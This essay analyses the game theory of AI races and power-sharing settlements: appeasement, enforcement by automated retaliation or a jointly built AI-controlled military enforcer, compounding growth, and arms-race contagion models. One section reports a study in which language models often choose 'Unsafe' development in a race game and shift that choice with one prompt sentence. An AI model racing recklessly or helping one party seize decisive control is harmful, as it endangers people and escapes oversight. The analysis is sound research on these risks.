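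### Appeasing a contender with unknown aims

In practice, the rival won't know which sequence it is in. Powell's *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, also from 1996, models a state that is unsure how far its opponent's ambitions go. The state may fight an opponent that a modest concession would have satisfied if it stands firm too early, but it faces a stronger opponent if it waits too long.

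The first demand in the table is the same in both versions, so the rival can't tell from it which version is true. Suppose the cautious rival grants it and then finds out. If the demands will stop, the rival ends up with 4,000 units. If they won't, it can still race, but its chance of winning is now 41%, down from 50%. Granting the first demand is therefore better unless the rival is more than about 82% sure that the demands will never stop.

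Appeasement can be reasonable even when it will probably fail, if the first concession is small and the rival learns from it in time. Handing over a decisive technology would meet neither condition. It is safer to offer the holdout things that add little to its power, such as claims on distant galaxies that nobody can use for a long time. But those claims are only promises, so the holdout has to trust its rivals to honour them.

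### Four ways to make the bargain hold

Forethought's paper on early agreements discusses ways to enforce a deal between great powers, which have no higher authority to appeal to. Sanctions and a damaged reputation won't deter a power that expects to win everything by breaking its word.

**Balanced growth.** The powers could expand in step and punish small violations as they occur. This can work only if each can see what the other has, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. Forethought compares this to the SALT and START treaties, which relied on satellites and inspections to limit nuclear arsenals. The powers might also keep the ability to disable each other's AI, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both sides vulnerable by restricting defences.

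This remedy depends heavily on the holdout's preferences. With an equal split, a power with logarithmic utility will keep to the deal until its chance of winning passes about 92%, but a risk-neutral one only until it passes 50%. The balance of power therefore has to be much closer to even if the holdout is risk-neutral. Forethought worries that a power could build the decisive technology in secret, and a risk-neutral holdout would need less secret progress than a cautious one before it was tempted to break the deal.

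The powers could negotiate in stages, with a first agreement covering only the resources they can use within about twenty years. Forethought cites as a precedent the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after thirty years because its signatories didn't know what Antarctica would be worth. But whoever is stronger at the review will get better terms, so both sides may start racing beforehand.

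Short agreements limit how much the powers can lose through one bad deal, but they suit a risk-neutral holdout better than a permanent division does. The holdout has little reason to fear a later review of the terms, since waiting doesn't change the share it can demand on average, while its cautious rival gives up the certainty that made the settlement attractive.

Each power could use automated systems to commit itself to the agreement. It could give AI systems the authority to retaliate against a violation, even when its leaders would rather back down. It could also install systems that would damage its own side if it broke the agreement. Forethought compares automated retaliation to "Dead Hand", a mechanism for automatic nuclear retaliation, but expects AI to allow more proportionate responses.

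The penalty has to suit the holdout's preferences. Suppose a risk-neutral power holds half of everything and could seize the rest with an 80% chance of success. To deter it, the system would have to destroy more than three-eighths of the power's winnings. A power with logarithmic utility in the same position wouldn't need deterring. A power that wanted only total control wouldn't care how much wealth it lost, so the system would have to stop it from winning at all.

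Self-commitment could also make a large promise from the paying side believable. In both cases, the other side has to verify that the system will do what its owner claims, which Forethought thinks could be difficult.

The powers could jointly build an impartial, AI-controlled military force strong enough to defeat any violator. Once such a force exists, the holdout has almost no chance of winning, so it matters far less whether it is cautious, risk-neutral or obsessed with control. A larger share of resources also no longer improves its odds, so concessions stop leading to further demands.

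Historically, an enforcer of such a bargain would have been the greatest prize for anyone who could capture it. Forethought suggests that jointly designed AI systems could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, and that the powers could gradually merge some of their functions, as European states did with trade policy. It also mentions a proposal by Goldstein and Salib to develop frontier AI jointly. Merging means a power would lose more by breaking the bargain, so its effect still depends on how much the holdout minds that loss.

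Even the enforcer depends on what the holdout wants while the powers are building it. A risk-neutral contender will want full compensation before it gives up its chance of winning, and one that wants only total control will refuse unless the others can force it to comply. Either might cooperate at first, hoping to capture the enforcer before it is finished.

Forethought is "fairly unsure" whether such a deal is possible but more hopeful than not, and notes that the powers could combine these mechanisms. But the powers would have to trust the mechanisms early, when the systems are least tested. If they wait for better evidence, the holdout may become strong enough to refuse the deal.

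## What unlimited expansion does to an agreed split

An expansionist can end up with nearly everything without breaking a settlement. If the settlement fixes who owns what at the start and leaves each party free to use its share as it likes, a party that spends little and reinvests the rest will outgrow the others.

Suppose an expansionist agrees to take 10% of all resources, and contented parties hold the other 90%. Everyone earns a 30% return each year. The expansionist reinvests 90% of its return, so its holdings grow by 27% a year. The others reinvest half and consume the rest, so theirs grow by 15%. The ratio of the expansionist's holdings to theirs grows by a factor of 1.27/1.15 each year, so it closes the initial ninefold gap in ln 9 / ln(1.27/1.15), or about 22 years. After about 44 years it holds 90%.

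The others own 22 times what they started with by the time the expansionist catches up, even though they have consumed 15% of their holdings every year. But a party with most of the resources may be able to take the rest, just as a concession can strengthen the side that receives it.

The final split depends on how much the total can grow before it reaches some physical limit.

| Growth of the total before it stops | Years taken | Expansionist's final share |
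|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 14 | 32% |
| 100 times | 27 | 62% |
| 1,000 times | 38 | 82% |

The thousandfold growth in resources that Drexler expected to make sharing easy also gives an expansionist more time to compound its share. If it is free to reinvest, a risk-neutral contender with an even chance of winning a race could do better by accepting a tenth than by holding out for a fixed half.

The others could prevent this by also reinvesting 90%, which would keep the split at 90/10. Their first-year consumption would fall from 13.5 units to 2.7 (out of 100 in total), and their consumption would take about 16 years to overtake the level it would otherwise have reached. This is a form of defensive racing, which the settlement was meant to make unnecessary.

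### Whether returns stay high

The example assumes that returns stay at 30% however much capital accumulates, but historically they have tended to fall as capital grows. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain that hammers become less valuable when there aren't enough hands to use them. As the wealthy accumulated more capital, each unit earned less and workers were paid more. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to their essay, adds that by most estimates firms can't substitute capital for labour easily enough for runaway accumulation.

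Full automation would remove this limit, because machines would supply the labor. In a note introducing the essay, Patel predicts that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors will probably control all the galaxies, and he sees no obvious solution. If returns were only 5%, the expansionist would need about 114 years to catch up. But with returns that low, the abundance that makes a settlement attractive would also take much longer to arrive.

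People can be patient out of altruism as well as greed. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that altruists may save more than others because they care about future people. It adds that selfish people who don't discount their own futures would gain in the same way, and that the major decisions may come too soon for savings to matter. In the example, a race that ends in five years leaves the expansionist with about 15%.

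### When bigger economies grow faster

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls the essay speculative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

Two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks this would change once AI could do both cognitive and physical work, because a country could turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect growth to accelerate significantly. His illustrative equation is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. In this model, a country with twice the output initially grows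 twice as fast, and its lead widens until it produces more than 99% of the world's output.

This kind of growth would put a small expansionist at a disadvantage. Suppose the two sides in the earlier example don't trade, and each follows Davidson's equation, with its growth scaled by the fraction it reinvests. The side with 90% of the resources now extends its lead, even though it consumes half its returns. The expansionist wins only if it starts with more than about 36% of the resources. A settlement that gives the expansionist a small share may therefore be safe under accelerating growth but unsafe under steady growth.

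Davidson's argument is weaker once he allows for trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He finds that plausible for an AI leader. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

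No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines a threefold fall in everyone's output, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. If economies eventually double every year or even every week, the leader would soon recover, and it might avoid most of the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually.

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Imitation is easier than discovery, and a government that wanted to stop it would have to block spies, hackers and its own exporters. American AI companies, for example, would want to sell their services to German factories, and the resulting robots would be in Germany. He concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks an alliance might make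 that effort against authoritarian rivals, or a small group might do so after seizing power in a coup.

A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong thinks he overestimates this obstacle. The commenter argues that once AIs do the research, no human will know the secrets well enough to leak them, and that it might be easier to stop AIs from leaking than a whole industry of people. Even a small nation with a big enough head start could then outgrow other countries, unless they attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is a reasonable argument about leaks, but a weaker reply to the point about robots in German factories.

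A settlement could make it easier or harder for the others to keep up with an expansionist. Requiring everyone to share technology would help them. But if the settlement only guaranteed open trade, the expansionist could learn from everyone else's inventions while hiding its own, without breaking the rules.

Members of a dominant bloc would also have to worry about one another. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, of whom 51 combine to outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Fear of this might stop the 51 from combining in the first place, although he thinks a shared ideology, or a single government that could prevent a split, would overcome that fear.

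A company would find this harder. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on frontier AI, $1 trillion of physical capital, and nine months to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. Its capital would have to double every month. He originally expected doubling to take about a year, which would bring the company to only $1.7 trillion in that time. He has since added that a burst of progress in AI software could make monthly doubling more plausible.

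### Resources that go to whoever arrives first

Davidson's other route to dominance is to claim resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that captured the rest could make everything on earth economically trivial. If countries claimed space in proportion to their output, their shares wouldn't change, but a temporary lead would become permanent. Shares would change if a country with 60% of world output could seize 90% of the solar system, and Davidson leaves open whether it could.

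*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonization farther out in space if nobody enforces property rights. Colonists send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, where each seed grows into a colony that sends out more seeds. The first to arrive owns the oasis. Hanson assumes that colonists vary in what they want, that colonies act independently, and that the process runs for a long time.

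Under those assumptions, only colonists who spend whatever resources it takes to stay at the frontier will remain there. A colony that saves some resources to enjoy falls behind, and its faster neighbours take the next stars. Competition becomes so wasteful that, on average, only one of all the seeds launched from an oasis survives to found another colony. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

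A settlement that divides only what people own today would leave this competition open. The expansionist could respect every border on Earth and still capture most future wealth by launching first and devoting more resources to speed.

Hanson's result depends on enough generations for selection to work. *Space races* points out that his colonists go through many generations because they travel short distances, and that long journeys would produce few, which might weaken the effects of competition. Contented parties could also expand as fast as the expansionist and start enjoying their stars once nothing was left to claim. Instructions to do so would add almost nothing to a probe's weight. This is the same remedy as reinvesting 90%, but it requires self-restraint for much longer.

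### Why reckless gambling may not remove the expansionist

Some ambitious contenders will probably ruin themselves before they can affect an agreed split. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considers a gambler who bets at even money on tips received over an unreliable wire. If each tip is right with probability q, staking everything on every bet gives the highest average capital, (2q)^N times the starting amount after N bets, so a linear maximiser would do this. But if the betting continues indefinitely, the gambler goes broke with probability one.

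Kelly's alternative is to maximise the average logarithm of capital by staking a fraction 2q − 1 of it on each bet, where q is the probability that a tip is right. If q is 60%, the stake is 20% of capital. The table shows the results of ten such bets for gamblers who begin with 100 units.

| Result after ten bets | Stakes everything | Stakes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 619 | 148 |
| Median | 0 | 122 |
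| Best | 102,400 | 619 |
| Worst | 0 | 11 |
| Chance of ending with nothing | 99.4% | 0% |

The linear gambler's average is more than four times higher, but it comes entirely from the 0.6% chance of winning all ten bets. In the other 99.4% of cases, only the logarithmic gambler has anything left.

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe a similar result they proved in 1992 for traders in a market. A trader who saves at the highest rate and divides investments according to the true probabilities of each outcome will eventually own everything, unless another does equally well. Such a trader behaves as though it had logarithmic utility. They also report later work on economies with a complete set of markets and bounded total resources, where survival depends on patience and accurate beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

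None of this protects a settlement from a patient expansionist. The trader who wins in the 1992 result, like the party that reinvests 90%, saves as much as possible and never stakes everything. Such selection would remove the reckless contenders and leave the cautious one that wants everything.

Kelly's result also doesn't help if the race is a single decisive gamble, because it requires a gambler who can reinvest winnings in further bets. Kelly notes that if the game ends after a fixed number of bets, the choice of strategy depends on how much the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. A linear contender with a 60% chance of winning the race would have no rivals left to bet against if it won.

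Earlier gambles might eliminate the contender, but not reliably. A contender that stakes everything on three double-or-nothing bets in a row, each with a 60% chance of winning, has a 22% chance of surviving with eight times its original resources. If five contenders do this independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one survives.

A contender can also avoid ruin by spreading its resources over many separate bets. Hanson treats his colonists as risk-neutral for this reason. If one type of colonist sends out a huge number of seeds, and each faces its own dangers, losing some of them hardly threatens the type. He is less confident about dangers that would strike a whole region together. An AI with many independent projects might likewise take risks on each without endangering itself, but a bid for world domination would put all of them at stake.

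### When the cautious majority becomes rich

The contented parties may also come to want more without limit. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that as people become richer, they spend more of each additional unit on the wants that are hardest to satisfy. Once they have enough houses and holidays, they may spend the rest on something they value linearly. That could be altruism, but it could also be shrines to themselves, thousands of blissful copies of their own minds, or more galactic art than a rival has. Forethought's summary of the paper, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, also mentions people who collect galaxies "like stamps".

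A small linear want can greatly change the smallest share a contender would accept instead of racing. Suppose a contender gets utility ln(*c*) from spending *c* units on ordinary wants and *a*/1,000 from spending *a* units on galaxies. It spends its first 1,000 units on ordinary wants and the rest on galaxies. The next table gives the smallest share it would accept if it has an even chance of winning the race and the loser keeps 1 unit.

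| Total resources | Minimum share, ordinary wants only | Minimum share, with galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 49.7% |

The contender looks strongly risk-averse when resources are scarce and close to risk-neutral when they are plentiful. If both contenders have these preferences, the surplus from settling stays at about 5,900 units however large the total becomes. As a share of the total, the surplus falls from 59% when there are 10,000 units to 0.6% when there are a million.

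*Convergence and Compromise* gives one piece of evidence that wealth doesn't automatically make people altruistic. Billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth, but they give away only around $50 billion. That figure doesn't show whether they value the rest linearly. Many may just want security or status, and it is hard to know what anyone would want if they had a galaxy's resources.

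The paper also points out that people who bargain now might be satisfied with goods they would soon have enough of, but once rich, they would bargain over the wants that never run out. This is another reason to settle early, but it also means a settlement has to hold parties to terms they may later regret, including parties that everyone correctly regarded as cautious when they signed.

### Terms that would keep the split from drifting

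The parties could cap growth. If the agreement limited everyone to 15% a year, the expansionist in the first example would stay at 10% of the total. After 22 years it would have about 220 units instead of nearly 2,000, so it would want a larger starting share in return. The contented parties would lose nothing, since they were growing at 15% anyway. But inspectors would have to know what every party was building, and a rival outside the settlement could overtake all the members while they kept to the limit.

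Alternatively, they could define each share as a proportion of whatever exists, and transfer resources whenever holdings drift. After one year, the expansionist would have 12.7 units out of 116.2 and would have to hand over about 1.1. This keeps the split constant even if preferences change. However, the expansionist would keep only a tenth of each extra unit it produced, so it would have good reason to stop investing or to hide what it made. The parties could reduce this problem by applying the proportion only to things that threaten others, such as computing power and weapons. A party that wanted paperclips could then make as many as it liked, while one that wanted control would gain less from expanding.

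The parties could also allocate unclaimed resources in advance, so that arriving first no longer gave ownership. They would give up little by conceding such claims now, but enforcing them would be difficult. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange about his model, Hanson warned that the effort needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the others rises roughly exponentially with their lead. Inspecting probes before they leave the solar system would be far easier, while the parties can still stop one another. Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of behaviours at the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, which fits the case for acting early.

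Advance allocation would also need rules about resale. An impatient party might sell a distant galaxy cheaply for something it could enjoy today. *Convergence and Compromise* notes that such trade could transfer the future to patient buyers much faster than saving would. An expansionist could therefore buy most of the universe without launching probes early.

Allocating space in advance and setting proportional limits on dangerous capabilities would together probably work better than a general cap on growth, because they restrict the expansionist's power without making everyone poorer. Parties that never wanted to dominate anyone would still face inspections and limits, and they will probably accept them only if they believe that someone else in the settlement might want to dominate others.

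## How doubt about one rival makes the others race

Suspicion of one member may persuade the others to accept inspections and limits, but it can also make them race. In defensive racing, a contender that would rather keep to its share abandons the settlement because it fears that a rival is about to. How much suspicion it takes to trigger this depends on what each contender believes about the others' types, meaning their private preferences.

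Under some conditions, very little doubt about a rival is enough to start an arms race. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two players who always arm, even though each almost certainly prefers peace. The model develops an idea from Thomas Schelling, who imagined an armed householder and an armed burglar meeting at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

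### From 5% to everyone

In the model, two players decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it makes a small gain and its rival suffers a large loss. The cost of building differs between players, and each player knows only its own.

For most players, building costs more than the small gain, so they like mutual restraint best. But it costs less than the large loss, so they would build if they were sure their rival would. For a few players, building costs less than the small gain, and they build whatever they expect their rival to do.

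Suppose a contender gains 1 by racing while its rival holds back and loses 20 by holding back while its rival races. Its cost of racing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. If it thinks its rival will race with probability p, racing gains it 1 with probability 1 − p and avoids the loss of 20 with probability p. It should therefore race if its cost is below (1 − p) + 20p = 1 + 19p.

The 5% of contenders with costs below 1 always race. Every contender knows this, so p, the chance that its rival races, is at least 5%, and racing is worthwhile for anyone with a cost below 1.95, or 9.75% of contenders. That raises p to at least 9.75% and the cutoff to 2.85, which covers 14.3% of contenders. The cutoff keeps rising in this way until everyone races. Racing then costs a contender 10 on average and gains it nothing, because its rival races too. Even the contenders that always race would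 be better off if neither side did.

If costs can instead be as high as 40, only 2.5% of contenders always race. The total who race then rises to 3.7%, then to 4.3%, and levels off near 4.8%. The next table gives the result for several maximum costs.

| Highest possible racing cost | Contenders that always race | Contenders that race in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 100% |
| 21 | 4.8% | 50% |
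| 25 | 4% | 17% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 9% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 4.8% |

The share of contenders that always race hardly changes between the first two rows, so the difference must come from how many contenders are only slightly more reluctant than the ones already racing. An extra percentage point of fear raises the cutoff by 0.19. If costs run up to 20, that draws in another 0.95% of contenders, so each step adds almost as much fear as the one before. If costs run up to 40, it draws in less than 0.5% and the process dies out. The steps add up the same way as the holdout's repeated demands for concessions.

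The general requirement, which Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, is that F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c. Here F(c) is the proportion of players with costs up to c, and d is the loss from holding back against an armed rival. If it holds, an arms race is the only equilibrium, which means the only pair of strategies from which neither player would want to depart. (The theorem also assumes that every cost is below d. With a maximum of 19, each step adds 5.3 percentage points and everyone races after nineteen.)

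Making aggressive contenders rarer doesn't prevent a race as long as the condition holds. If costs run up to 20 and the gain from racing alone is 0.1, only 0.5% of contenders would always race, but a race is still certain in the only equilibrium.

However, this takes an implausibly long chain of reasoning. In the original example, half of all contenders race after 14 steps and 90% after 45. With a gain of 0.1, it takes 139 steps to reach half. No real leader reasons through that many steps about what rivals think, so the certainty is best read as a limit. The first few steps are much more believable, and they already nearly triple the number of racers. Contenders that can watch one another for years may also get through the later steps by reacting to events rather than working them out in advance.

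### Who has to doubt whom

In the model, doubt about the aggressive contenders forces everyone to race only if there is also doubt about the ordinary ones. Suppose 5% of contenders always race, as before, but everyone knows that the rest have costs between 9 and 11. A 5% risk justifies racing only for a contender with a cost below 1.95, and none of the ordinary contenders has a cost that low, so the fear doesn't spread. Everyone might still race if everyone expected it, but a small doubt no longer forces them to.

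Each contender must also be unsure of the other's preferences. Baliga and Sjöström note that no contagion can occur if one player's preferences are common knowledge. For example, if everyone knows that one contender's cost is 10, that contender has no reason to race unless it thinks its rival is more than 47% likely to race. Its rival knows this and can hold back too, unless it belongs to the 5% that always race.

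The earlier model of two powers sharing 10,000 units gives a rough idea of how strong this effect is. Suppose a settlement guarantees each power half. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, but a power that races while the other holds back has an 80% chance. A risk-neutral power would race even if the other held back, because racing alone brings it an average of 8,000 units instead of 5,000. It therefore acts as the aggressive type, although it has no wish to harm anyone.

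A power with logarithmic utility values its half at 3.70 and racing alone at 3.2, so it would rather hold back if its rival does too. But if its rival races, racing too is worth 2 and holding back is worth 0.8. It should therefore race once it thinks its rival is more than 29% likely to do so. Greater abundance makes it a little more willing to hold back. With a million units to share, the threshold rises to 33%, but no amount of abundance could raise it above 40%, because more abundance also means a larger loss from holding back while the rival races.

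Adding contenders makes the problem worse. In the safer version of the contagion example, costs run up to 40. If a contender that holds back loses 20 when at least one rival races, each contender races with a probability of 4.8% when there are two contenders, 18% when there are three and 46% when there are five. Half of these contenders have costs above 20 and would never race, so with five contenders, almost all of those who could be frightened into racing do race.

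These examples treat contenders' types as independent, but in AI they probably aren't. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) extends the model to rivals whose preferences are related, as when both want the same oil field but are unsure what it is worth. Similarly, a company that comes to believe advanced AI is worth more than it had thought will suspect that its rivals now think so too. That makes the keenest contenders more fearful. But if preferences are very closely related, each side has little doubt about the other, which can make mutual restraint possible again.

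### When fear holds a contender back

So far, expecting a rival to race has always been a reason to race, but the 2009 paper also covers cases where it is a reason not to. A player gets h from acting aggressively alone and h − c if both do so, and loses d if it holds back against an aggressive rival. (In the first example, d is 20, c is 1, and h is 1 minus the racing cost.) If d is larger than c, being beaten is the greater danger, so a player who fears that its rival will be aggressive has more reason to be aggressive too. If c is larger than d, a clash is the greater danger, and the same fear gives the player more reason to hold back.

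Suppose catastrophe would probably follow if both contenders raced, so c is 30 while d is still 20. A contender with an h of 5 gains 5 − 10p by racing, where p is the probability it assigns to its rival racing. It will race if p is below 50% and otherwise back down.

This doesn't rescue the settlement. As some contenders back down, their rivals become bolder, which makes more contenders back down. Baliga and Sjöström find that when one side is known from the start to be more hostile, it becomes very aggressive and the other side is intimidated. That leaves one race, which the contender everyone was worried about wins.

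The two cases also call for opposite policies. If fear makes rivals race, a contender should reassure them, but if fear deters them from racing, it should look tough. American strategists disagreed about which policy to follow during the Cold War. Baliga and Sjöström's 2009 paper quotes Joseph Nye's observation that people often treat the First World War as an unwanted spiral and the Second as a failure to deter Hitler. A contender in an AI race may not know which case it faces.

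### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when speed is risky. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies, and analysed data from 338 of them. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

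The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

The table below shows the average earnings, calculated from the rules, of players who make the same choice in every round. It also shows how often real players chose Unsafe from the second round on.

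| Maximum setback risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 56% |

At the two higher risks, players limited to one choice would face the dilemma in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Both do best if both choose Safe, but if one chooses Unsafe, the other does better by choosing Unsafe too. The actual players had a further temptation, because a single Unsafe round was enough to beat an opponent who always chose Safe. Doing this in a nine-round race would have earned about 99 units on average, even at the highest risk.

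Before the race, each participant also chose one of six gambles on a coin flip, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. This standard measure of risk preference didn't significantly predict unsafe choices, and the 60% and 90% groups didn't differ either. The researchers had predicted both effects.

They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times higher if its opponent had just done so. This looks like defensive racing, but the effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the analysis planned in advance. That analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

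The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in one of the two full models (p = 0.048). The effect was smaller and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, however, those who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory and don't establish causes.

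### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tested seven language models on the same game, with 60 records of play from each, and compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

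The best predictor of the next move was the opponent's previous move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, and its own position in the race for GPT-5-nano. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest setback risk and almost never at the highest, which is close to the best strategy given the table of earnings.

The researchers then told some models what kind of executive they were playing, on a six-step scale from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious to the most risk-taking executive raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. Among people, measured risk preference had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015).

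The coin flips measured a preference that people already had, while the description told the model how to behave, so the two results aren't directly comparable. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding on only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules 97% of the time but calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. In another trial, choices changed when the researchers swapped the arbitrary letters that stood for Safe and Unsafe.

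### What this means for utility curves

These results might seem to count against an account of settlement based on how much contenders value extra resources. If attitudes to risk don't predict who races, it may not matter whose utility is concave.

However, the human experiment is a weak test of that account. The £2 prize and the coin-flip stakes were far too small for diminishing returns to matter. Under the rules, cautious and bold players also had reason to make similar choices. Almost anyone would accept a 10% risk of a setback for a good chance at 100 units, and players who were behind risked nothing by choosing Unsafe unless they caught up, because setbacks affected only winners. These incentives are enough to explain why people who had fallen behind might take more risks, even if they were neither reckless nor afraid.

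In the contagion model, two contenders with identical utility curves will act differently if one expects its rival to hold back and the other doesn't. The utility curve sets how suspicious a contender must be before it starts to race, such as 29% for the logarithmic power, but whether it races also depends on how suspicious it actually is. Negotiators who know that every party is risk-averse therefore still don't know whether the settlement will hold.

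A contender that races may be an expansionist, or it may be a cautious one whose suspicion of a rival has passed the 29% threshold. Rivals who treat racing as proof of ambition will overestimate how many expansionists there are, and their extra suspicion will cause more racing.

The study of language models raises a further problem for AI contenders. If one sentence in a prompt can shift a model's unsafe play by 50 points or more, the model's apparent attitude to risk depends partly on who writes the prompt. That helps a developer who wants a cautious AI, but rivals have little reason to be reassured by caution that the developer could quickly remove.

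### Races with no aggressor

In some models, contenders race even though none of them is aggressive. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, models two identical countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The study defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates by neglecting safety.

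The first country to succeed gets A and the second gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other's chance of coming first falls from one half to x. If either accelerates, both lose c from the added danger. A country that accelerates when its rival doesn't therefore raises its expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the outcome depends on whether this gain is more than c.

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 25%, so that accelerating is worth an extra 20. If the danger reduces the payoff by 10, both countries accelerate whatever they expect the other to do. Each ends up with 50, but both would have had 60 if neither had accelerated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and knowing more about the rival's intentions wouldn't help, because each country would accelerate even against a rival it fully trusted.

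If the danger reduces payoffs by 30, a country no longer gains by accelerating against a careful rival. Both countries can keep to the normal pace and get 60, but they can also end up accelerating together and getting 30. RAND's model assumes that each country knows the other's payoffs. If a country is unsure of them, then with the same numbers it does better by accelerating when it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to accelerate. The danger doesn't deter it, because in this model one reckless country creates the whole danger and a second adds nothing. If a second racer added much more danger, fear could hold a country back.

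A settlement can change which of these games the countries are playing. If the danger means a loss of 10 and the settlement guarantees the second country 70 instead of 20, accelerating is worth only 7.5, less than that loss, so mutual restraint becomes stable. This is a version of Drexler's case for abundance.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose a pace and keep to it for many rounds, receiving smaller benefits from AI along the way. If the danger carries a loss of 10, restraint is stable only if these smaller benefits are higher at the normal pace than for a country that accelerates alone. The difference has to be at least 1.1 per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and at least 10 if the chance is 50%. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as contenders come to believe that AGI is close.

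*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the market exceeds a critical size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms also shifts the industry towards speed and raises the risk of disaster. This race doesn't require any firm to want to dominate the others, so excluding or buying off the most ambitious contender might do little to change it.

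### Whether racing provokes the race it fears

Racing may bring about the outcome the racer feared, even though it is often defended as a precaution. Abraham and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which each actor that accelerates puts pressure on the others to follow. If that is right, a contender deciding whether to race should count its rival's reaction as a drawback.

This makes a large difference in the 10,000-unit model, where the 29% threshold assumed that the two powers chose at the same moment. If the rival would instead see the race begin and join in at once, racing can never give the cautious power better than an even chance, worth 2, while holding back is still worth 3.70 if the rival also holds back. The cautious power should then race only if it thinks the rival is more than 59% likely to race anyway.

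A risk-neutral power also has less reason to race if doing so provokes its rival to respond. Racing alone would raise its average from 5,000 units to 8,000. If its rival responds in time, the average rises by only half a unit, so a very slightly larger share would persuade it to stay in the settlement.

The argument holds only if the rival can detect racing in time to respond. A power that can build the decisive system in secret, or finish before anyone can respond, provokes nobody and keeps its 80% chance. The argument also offers little reassurance to a contender that is already more than 59% sure its rival will race, because it expects that rival to race even if unprovoked. For contenders less certain than that, arrangements that make racing visible early are valuable even if they can't punish it.

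### Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its policy on dangerous capabilities. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

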